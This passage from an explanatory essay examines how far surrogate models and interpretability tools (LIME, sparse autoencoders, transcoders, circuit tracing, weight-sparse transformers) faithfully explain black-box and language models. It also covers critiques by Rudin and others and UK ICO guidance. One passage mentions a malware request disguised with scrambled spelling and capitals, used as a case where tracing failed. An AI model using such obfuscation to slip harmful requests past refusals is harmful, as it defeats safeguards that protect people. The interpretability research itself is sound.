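About 200 terms matched the fidelity of the full set that Butler and colleagues extracted from the trees. That is a small number compared with 2ⁿ but still too many for a reader, since even eight weights without interactions were too many in the apartment experiments. A reader could look at only the five largest terms, but the R² for 200 terms doesn't measure how faithful those five are on their own. Both teams acknowledge that interactions are hard to read.

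Two papers support the assumption that few interactions matter. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that the vast majority of interactions were close to zero across several language models and data sets. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the top 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced a model's outputs on every possible masked input. But a small percentage can still be many interactions. With ten words, 3% of the possible interactions is about 31, but with twenty it is over 31,000.

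If the queries are too expensive, an analyst can use a cheaper model instead. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) takes text written by a closed model, has a smaller open model estimate how likely that text is under different masks, and fits a weighted linear surrogate to the estimates. The explanation applies to the closed model only if masking affects both models in the same way. Chlenski and colleagues' results on deleting single words cast doubt on this.

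### Surrogates for a model's internal activity

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the token as a long list of numbers called an activation. These numbers are hard to interpret individually because one number often responds to several unrelated concepts.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A "feature" here is a learned pattern of internal activity instead of an input such as income. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, write the approximation as

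activation ≈ constant + sum of (strength of each feature × its direction)

Training minimises

squared reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

This has the same form as LIME's objective, with λ as the penalty for using another feature. The largest dictionaries in their experiments had about a million features, with at most about 650 active at once.

A sparse autoencoder only describes the model's state at one point, while a transcoder approximates part of the model's processing. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output using a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability,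 in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features and leaves attention unchanged. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The result, which the paper calls a replacement model, is a global surrogate because it runs on any text.

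The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts whose next token the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. Even so, 50% is low fidelity for a surrogate with millions of features. Small errors in early layers accumulate because they change the inputs to later layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, still cites the 50% figure.

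Agreement can be much higher on a narrow set of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested replacement models on prompts about how AI agents handle memory, and the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues used different models, transcoders and prompt selection, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the smaller domain.

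### A domain of one prompt

To study a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the scaling factors it uses to normalise activations, and the transcoder's error at each layer and token. They then hold the patterns and factors fixed and add the errors back, so the local model reproduces every activation and output exactly.

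The local replacement model's guaranteed domain is a single input, like that of the rule "refuse" for one refused applicant. Unlike that rule, it also divides the output into contributions from features and predicts the effect of strengthening or weakening a feature. Researchers can test the prediction by making the same change in the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local version to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it farther away. In their tests, the two models responded fairly similarly one layer after a change, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means that two changes point in the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, and the effects diverged more in size than in direction.

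Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstructed activations better. A researcher who chose a transcoder by reconstruction error alone might therefore pick one that predicts the effects of interventions less accurately.

### Reconstruction and the number of active features

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of 11.5% with an average of 88 active features per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model from Anthropic, had 30 million features and a higher error of 21.7%, even though more features were active per token (235).

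These percentages matter because even small reconstruction errors can make a language model much worse at predicting text. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Gao and colleagues inserted the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder into GPT-4. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Even at 88 features per token, a 20-token prompt would have about 1,760 active features and far more connections between them, which is too many for a person to follow. Ameisen and colleagues therefore draw a graph of how the features affect the output and remove the least influential parts. The table gives their results for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important parts of the graph comes from identified sources rather than error terms or removed parts.

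| Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

Increasing the graph from 27 to 55 nodes raises completeness by 0.12, while the last 99 nodes add only 0.04. A 27-node graph leaves out over 40% of the relevant input.

A stricter measure, the replacement score, gives the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt without passing through an error. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tested its method on 100 prompts with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model. With 360 active features per token, the method had a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617, so almost 40% of the influence still passed through unexplained errors. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports scores of about 0.95 and 0.8 on two smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. But *Cross-Layer TopK* excluded prompts whose next token was easy to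 predict, which makes its test harder.

Researchers can also improve reconstruction by enlarging the dictionary, without making more features active at once. As with regional surrogates, this moves some of the complexity elsewhere. The explanation of any one token stays short, but there are millions more features to interpret.

A sparsity penalty can also make individual features harder to understand. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for US cities and another for New York. Activating both on the words "New York" incurs twice the penalty of activating only the specific one, so training may produce a "US cities" feature that does not activate on "New York". Researchers call this feature absorption. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reduced it by masking during training, but the autoencoder then explained less of the variance.

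Two autoencoders can also have the same sparsity and the same error but preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this with a two-dimensional example in which each reconstruction distorts a different coordinate. If one coordinate encoded a text's language and the other its tone, one autoencoder would be useless for identifying the language and the other for identifying the tone.

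### Training on a narrower domain

The trade-off suggests that an autoencoder should do better if it covers a smaller domain. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with about 195,000 medical questions and answers, totalling about 50 million tokens. They trained autoencoders on one layer of each of two Gemma 2 models and compared them with *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of autoencoders trained on general text.

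At every sparsity level, the medical autoencoders explained about 15–20% more of the variance. Replacing the real activations with their reconstructions also did less harm to the model's predictions. The remaining error was smaller and harder to predict from the activation with a linear formula, which suggests that fewer simple features were missing.

This is good evidence that narrowing the domain improves fidelity at a given sparsity, but it may overstate the effect. O'Neill and colleagues put all the examples into a uniform format, so their autoencoders also benefited from a predictable layout. Their conclusion that an autoencoder of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain needs goes too far, since some error remained and nobody has a complete list of the features that medicine needs.

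The features also seem more relevant to medicine. Examples from the medical autoencoders include infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, while examples from *Gemma Scope* on the same kind of text include the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". A doctor would learn more from the medical features, but an analyst would need another autoencoder for legal contracts and a way to tell which one applies.

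### New kinds of input

An autoencoder trained on familiar text may fail on unfamiliar text without its usual scores showing the failure. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using simpler simplification methods and models small enough to test thoroughly.

They trained two-layer language models on sequences of nested brackets, such as "([]){}", with twenty types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict which bracket closes an earlier one. The researchers then simplified the numbers that the second layer uses to select an earlier bracket, keeping only the directions in which those numbers varied most.

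With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have concluded that the original couldn't generalize to new patterns.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, making the original model seem more capable than it was. Friedman and colleagues restricted the second layer's attention to the highest-scoring bracket instead of spreading it across several. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting. A simplification can therefore be faithful on one kind of unfamiliar input and not on another.

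They found a similar gap in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on those words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. They found no noticeable gap on more deeply nested Java code.

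One possible cause is that the researchers used familiar data to choose which directions to keep. If so, including unfamiliar data when making that choice would help. But a direction that varies too little to be kept can still matter a great deal on rare inputs, and more data might not fix that.

The experiments used small models and simplified one component at a time, so they don't show how often the same thing happens with transcoders in large models. Ameisen and colleagues give one suggestive example, a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graph at least made the failure visible, unlike a classical surrogate that gives a wrong answer without any warning.

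### Matching mechanisms

The lender's debt rule has to match only f's decisions, so it isn't wrong if f does its calculations in a different order. But researchers use transcoders to find out how a model arrives at its outputs, so a transcoder can match every output and still be wrong about how the model computes them.

Sparsity can encourage this error. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful* describes a toy model that computes a logical function in several steps. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced its behaviour with a sum of one-step calculations, and common sparsity penalties favoured that version because it used fewer active features.

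Something similar may happen in real models. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model an analogy between capitals and countries. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph included a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, but the cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. On this prompt, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other in the original model, it hides that process.

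The graphs omit some mechanisms entirely because the method holds attention fixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)". Although the local replacement model was exact on this prompt, the graph left out the key step, which was how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

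The features need interpreting too. An applicant knows what "income" means, but a transcoder feature is only a pattern of numbers until someone labels it, usually after reading passages where it is active. These labels can be wrong even for simple arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled one feature as detecting sums that end in 5. When they checked it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found that it detected a number ending in 6 added to a number ending in 9. Most features concern subjects where such a complete check is impossible.

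A label is in effect another surrogate for the feature it describes, and researchers can measure its fidelity. O'Neill and colleagues gave labels to a language model and asked it to predict which passages would activate each feature. The label "taste sensations" had an F1 score of 0.94, but so did the label for "a" and "an", so a high score doesn't mean the feature is informative. Training a model to be sparse from the start would remove the reconstruction error, but somebody would still have to label its features.

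## Whether a simplified model counts as an explanation

Some critics argue that even a surrogate that closely matches the black box does not explain it, and that calling the surrogate an explanation misleads people. The dispute is partly about words, but it has practical consequences. Under the EU court ruling described earlier, a lender must explain to a refused applicant the procedure it actually applied, and a surrogate may describe a different procedure.

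### The argument from scientific models

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates with the approximate models that scientists use. Their argument has three premises:

1. A surrogate works like a scientific model, because it approximates a complicated system and is reliable only over part of that system's range.
2. People can rely on such a model only if they know where it fails.
3. The people affected by automated decisions rarely learn where a surrogate fails.

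They conclude that surrogates can help experts but may mislead everyone else.

The main example is Newtonian physics. Schools teach it first and engineers use it for most everyday work, but it breaks down at very large and very small scales, where physicists need general relativity or quantum physics. Satellite navigation, for instance, would be too inaccurate if its designers ignored general relativity. An engineer who knows these limits can use Newton's laws safely, but someone who takes them as a complete account of the world will sometimes be badly wrong.

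The comparison is reasonable, but it makes surrogates look better than they are. Physicists can calculate how wrong Newton's laws are in a given case. For an object moving at speed v, Newton's formula for momentum is too low by a fraction of about v²/2c², where c is the speed of light. That is about five parts in a thousand trillion for a car on a motorway, and 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light. The lender's analyst has no such formula for her debt rule, which could be right for a renter who owes £3,900 and wrong for one who owes £3,800. But unlike physicists, who can't test every case they can invent, she can query f on as many invented applicants as she likes.

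The second premise is too strong. A child who has never heard of relativity can use Newton's laws, because everything she will ever throw moves slowly enough for them to work. Whether she needs to know a model's limits depends on how many of her questions fall outside its domain. Almost none fall outside the domain of Newton's laws, but many could fall outside that of the debt rule. The smaller the domain, the more a reader needs to know about its limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues sometimes make the more careful claim that surrogates can *reliably* explain only when recipients understand the surrogates' limitations, which seems right.

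There is little direct evidence for the third premise. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that researchers generally avoid testing surrogates and describing their domains fully, but this doesn't show what lenders or courts tell people. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues, who found that organisations often use explanations only for internal troubleshooting. If that is still typical, surrogates mislead few applicants because few see one, and the readers are mostly engineers, the people Mittelstadt and colleagues expect to benefit. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), reports that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. Neither source measures how often people who receive a surrogate also learn its domain.

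### Whether stating the domain is enough

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend that anyone who provides a surrogate should describe its limitations, its domain and why they chose that domain. If everyone did this, the third premise would be false and the argument would fail. Their objection is therefore to the way people currently use surrogates.

A good statement of the domain would also include what the analyst hasn't checked. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who sorted a model's properties into those that match the real system, those that don't, and those whose status is unknown. The analyst might know that her £4,000 limit works for renters on middling incomes and fails for homeowners, but not know whether it works for renters on £60,000. An applicant told only that it works for renters on middling incomes might assume that it works for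 the other two groups as well.

Readers may overlook even a complete statement, as the people in Fürnkranz and colleagues' film experiment seemed to ignore how many films a rule covered. It is safer to build the domain into the explanation, as an anchor does, because few people would apply "we refuse renters who owe more than £4,000" to a homeowner. But an anchor gives no information about applicants who don't meet its conditions, so a renter can't infer from it that she would be approved if she owed £3,500.

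Stating the domain also doesn't stop a lender from choosing a convenient one. Suppose f gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. If the lender limits the surrogate to a single postcode, everyone in the domain has the same one, so the surrogate can be perfectly faithful without mentioning it. The applicant would be misled even though the rule, the domain and the fidelity score were all accurate. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn about this kind of manipulation, in which an explainer picks the explanation least likely to make someone contest a decision. Asking the lender to justify its choice of domain would help only if somebody examined the justification.

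### Rudin's dilemma

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against using surrogates to justify black boxes in areas such as bail, parole and medicine. If a surrogate matched the black box perfectly, people could use it instead of the black box. If the match is imperfect, some explanations are wrong (a tenth of them at 90% agreement), and Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

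The first half of the dilemma is the objection Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg raise to a perfect global surrogate, but it counts against keeping the black box rather than using the surrogate.

The second half is less damaging than it sounds if the only problem is mismatched outputs. The lender knows f's decision about each applicant, so it can discard the surrogate when the surrogate's decision differs. But a surrogate can also match f's output while relying on a different feature, which is a more serious problem, as Rudin also thinks. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be non-linear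 and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. Comparing the linear model's output with COMPAS's for each defendant would not have shown whether COMPAS depended on race.

Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. This would be more honest, but it would not help a defendant who needs to know the actual reasons for a score.

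Two of her other points are more troubling for sparse surrogates. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider separately. A judge who could read the whole model would see that this factor was missing. A judge with only a sparse surrogate could not tell whether COMPAS ignores it or the surrogate dropped it to stay short, and might count it twice or not at all. Higher average fidelity would not remove this ambiguity, so anyone combining a model's output with other information needs a list of what the model itself uses.

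A simplified model can also leave typing errors unnoticed. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff independently make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one. A three-feature surrogate would give a defendant no reason to check the other 127 entries, although any of them could contain the mistake that changed the score.

### Local fidelity and limited purposes

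Rudin's dilemma applies most directly to global surrogates. If the debt rule matched f on every applicant in its domain, the lender would still need f for the other 94%. A complete set of such rules would replace f, but if it contained thousands of rules, nobody would be able to read it. Each rule could still be useful to the people it covered.

Limited fidelity can also be enough for a narrow purpose. Suppose a lender publishes only a surrogate, which approves 70% of homeowners and 40% of renters, and an independent auditor confirms that it matches f for 90% of each group. Then f approves at least 60% of homeowners and at most 50% of renters. A campaigner can conclude that f's approval rate is at least ten percentage points higher for homeowners, even though the surrogate is wrong about one person in ten. But the surrogate would be a poor basis for telling a particular renter why the lender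 refused her.

Finding faults requires even less of a surrogate. The students who saw LIME's explanations of the wolf classifier needed only a hint that snow mattered, and a developer could then test that suspicion on the classifier itself. Rudin objects that troubleshooting a black box with a surrogate means troubleshooting two models instead of one. That does add work, but wasting a developer's time on a false hint is much less serious than giving a court a false explanation that could keep someone in prison.

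### False models that help people understand

The most ambitious reply is that surrogates can explain even though they are false. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) sets out what he calls the rationalization objection, which is that a surrogate probably does not provide significant understanding because it computes a different function from the black box and is imperfectly faithful to it. Babic and colleagues (2021) call what people get from such a model "ersatz understanding".

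Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both faults, but points out that many successful scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas on the false assumption that its molecules do not interact. The van der Waals equation corrects for these interactions. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two pressures differ by less than half a percent. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 25% higher than the van der Waals equation does. Students still learn something true about gases from the ideal gas law, and physicists know when it is too inaccurate to use.

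Some useful models are much further from the truth. Vampire bats feed regurgitated blood to bats that failed to find a meal. To explain how this could have evolved, biologists model it as a repeated game in which bats that share benefit later. The model assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. These assumptions remove the effects of chance and sexual reproduction, so the benefit of sharing is easier to see.

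In Fleisher's view, LIME's distortions help in similar ways. A linear surrogate is simple enough to follow. It focuses on small changes around one case, which are the changes an applicant is most likely to make. It also sets the weights of minor features to zero, which shows readers what they can ignore. The philosophers Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa call this "flagging".

Flagging depends on the reader recognising the falsehood. Physicists know that molecules interact, so when a formula leaves out the interactions, they understand that the effect is too small to matter there. An applicant who sees no weight for job tenure can't tell whether tenure is unimportant, LIME reached its limit on the number of features, or a badly chosen kernel width cancelled the weight. A simplification that helps an expert can therefore deceive her. Fleisher thinks that Mittelstadt and colleagues draw the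 wrong conclusion from the comparison with science, but his reply doesn't seem to refute their premise about knowing a model's limits.

Fleisher's account provides a good test of whether a surrogate explains anything. He holds that people understand why something happened if they grasp, and can use, information about the relevant causal patterns. A feature is a cause of f's output if changing that feature alone changes the output in a regular way. If the surrogate uses debt, an analyst can lower the applicant's debt, leave everything else unchanged and check within seconds whether f's output changes as the surrogate predicts. A surrogate fails this test if it relies on a feature that is only correlated with the one f uses.

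His defence is also only in principle. He acknowledges that LIME and SHAP often identify different features as important, that adversaries can manipulate some methods, and that successful uses may currently be rare. He also agrees with the critics about what lenders owe applicants. Telling an applicant that her income was too low justifies the refusal only if income really drove it.

### Counterfactuals

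Mittelstadt and colleagues favour counterfactuals, which avoid approximating f. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have received the loan if she had earned £45,000. To find such a statement, a computer searches for an input c that minimises

λ × (f(c) − T)² + distance between c and x

Here x is the applicant's real data and T is the output she wants. The first term penalises any input c whose output differs from T, and the second keeps c close to x. A larger λ forces the output closer to T.

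Fidelity is perfect because the output for c comes from f itself. The explanation can also be very short, but the nearest suitable input may differ slightly in twenty features unless the distance measure favours changing only a few.

A counterfactual's weakness is its domain size, because it describes only one other input. Knowing that an income of £45,000 would be enough does not guarantee that £46,000 would be too. The counterfactual also holds everything else fixed, but by the time the applicant earns £45,000 she may have a new job and different debts. Wachter and colleagues suggest describing realistic combinations of changes, such as a higher income together with a change of career.

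Most refusals have many counterfactuals. The same applicant might also have been approved on her current income if she had owed £3,500. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several varied counterfactuals, since the smallest change is not always the most useful. But each one makes the explanation longer, and somebody has to choose which to include. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person and depend on facts outside the database. Paying off $1,000 might be easy for one applicant and impossible for another with the same recorded income.

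A true counterfactual can also hide an objectionable pattern. Suppose f requires renters to earn £45,000 and otherwise identical homeowners to earn only £32,000. Telling a renter that she needed £45,000 is accurate, but it doesn't show her that a homeowner would have needed less. A surrogate that covered both groups could reveal the difference. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that a single alternative case may not show whether a decision was justified, and that a surrogate with a well-understood domain can be more informative.

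The two methods work well together, since a surrogate amounts to a large collection of approximate counterfactuals. An analyst can use the debt rule to guess that the applicant would be approved if she owed £3,500, then query f to check the guess before telling her. This takes one query and catches any error the surrogate makes about that change.

### Models that are interpretable from the start

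Rudin's alternative is to use a model that people can read. The model is then its own explanation, so fidelity is perfect and the domain includes every input. The remaining trade-off is between comprehensibility and predictive accuracy, and she argues that it is often a myth.

Her main example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
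- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS produced it by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best list is hard in general, but for this data set CORELS found it in under a minute and proved that no other list did better on this measure.

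COMPAS is a weak baseline, because experts designed it by hand from surveys. Rudin thinks it would even be interpretable if its owner published it. Her stronger evidence is that standard machine learning methods also predict reoffending no better than interpretable ones, under many definitions of the outcome. She reports a similar result from a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models helped her team find and correct faults in the data, which improved accuracy more than switching algorithms did.

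These examples all use tables of meaningful facts, as lending does, so Rudin's argument is strong for the lender. It is weaker for text and images, as Weld and Bansal's comparison suggested, although she expects researchers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

She proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a version of the stricter rule in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists. This proof would be nearly impossible, since CORELS can rule out better rule lists but nobody can check every kind of model that someone might call interpretable. The milder rule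 seems more workable, and would have forced COMPAS's owner to publish a comparison with a list like the one above.

### Weight-sparse language models

Language models are a much harder case for Rudin's approach. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe an attempt at OpenAI to train more readable ones. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights (the strengths of the model's internal connections) in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

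They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The quotation mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One node detects the opening mark, another records its type, and an attention component copies the type to the end of the text.

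Reading a circuit also let the researchers predict a failure. One model determined how many brackets to close by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did make mistakes on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Mittelstadt and colleagues want people to know where a model fails, and here the researchers identified one such case from the mechanism without waiting for an error.

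However, a circuit is also a simplified model with a small domain, because it describes only one task. Gao and colleagues could make it more accurate only by including more connections, so the trade-off between fidelity, size and domain applies even in a model designed to be readable. The bracket circuit used six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers left out other components with another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

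The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Encouragingly, a larger model with the same number of non-zero weights was more capable and easier to interpret.

Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one, training the two together with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on when to end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. The sparse model here is again a surrogate, and they suggest making this approach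 practical by restricting it to a narrow but important domain, such as deception.

Because one weight can play different roles in different circuits, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether individual weights have explanations of their own that do not depend on a single task. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models did, far more than in ordinary models. These explanations cover a wider domain, but someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer would still need to combine many of them.

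### The UK regulator's guidance

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accepts surrogates but prefers interpretable models for many decisions about people. In *Task 3* of *Explaining decisions made with AI*, its guidance with The Alan Turing Institute, the ICO warns that surrogates and similar "supplementary" tools are often imperfect approximations and that relying on them too much may be misleading. It suggests fidelity as the primary goal and wants organisations to make clear to staff and the people affected that these tools do not give a full picture.

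According to the same guidance, organisations that use social or demographic data should prioritise interpretable models and avoid black boxes. The ICO adds that standards for credit decisions largely require fully transparent systems, so a lender that followed this advice would struggle to justify using f. An organisation that does choose a black box should have considered the risks beforehand and be able to give people meaningful information about the reasons for each result.

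The ICO's *Annexe 3* describes a "seemingly unavoidable trade-off" between making a surrogate simple enough to understand and making it complex enough to represent the black box. It recommends R² as a measure of fidelity, without mentioning how much R² depends on the test inputs. Domain size appears only in the entries on particular local methods. For LIME, the ICO acknowledges that the choice of neighbourhood is unsettled and can change the explanation. Because counterfactuals can't reveal harmful interactions inside the model, it recommends combining them with other tools.

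This guidance is good practice and has no statutory force, as the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute explain in *Part 2*. The ICO placed it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, but has not withdrawn it. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that in October the ICO still listed it among the guidance it was building on.

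Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The law firm Burges Salmon expected the code by the end of the year, in *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). The ICO (2026) still called it forthcoming in a report on online advertising dated 13 November.

The 2025 Act lets organisations make fully automated decisions in more circumstances. They must tell people about significant decisions, according to the government's summary, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*. The ICO's draft guidance on such decisions advises against overly technical explanations, according to *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* on the law blog Inside Privacy. More people may therefore receive short explanations of automated decisions, but the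 ICO's advice to disclose a surrogate's limits is still not binding.
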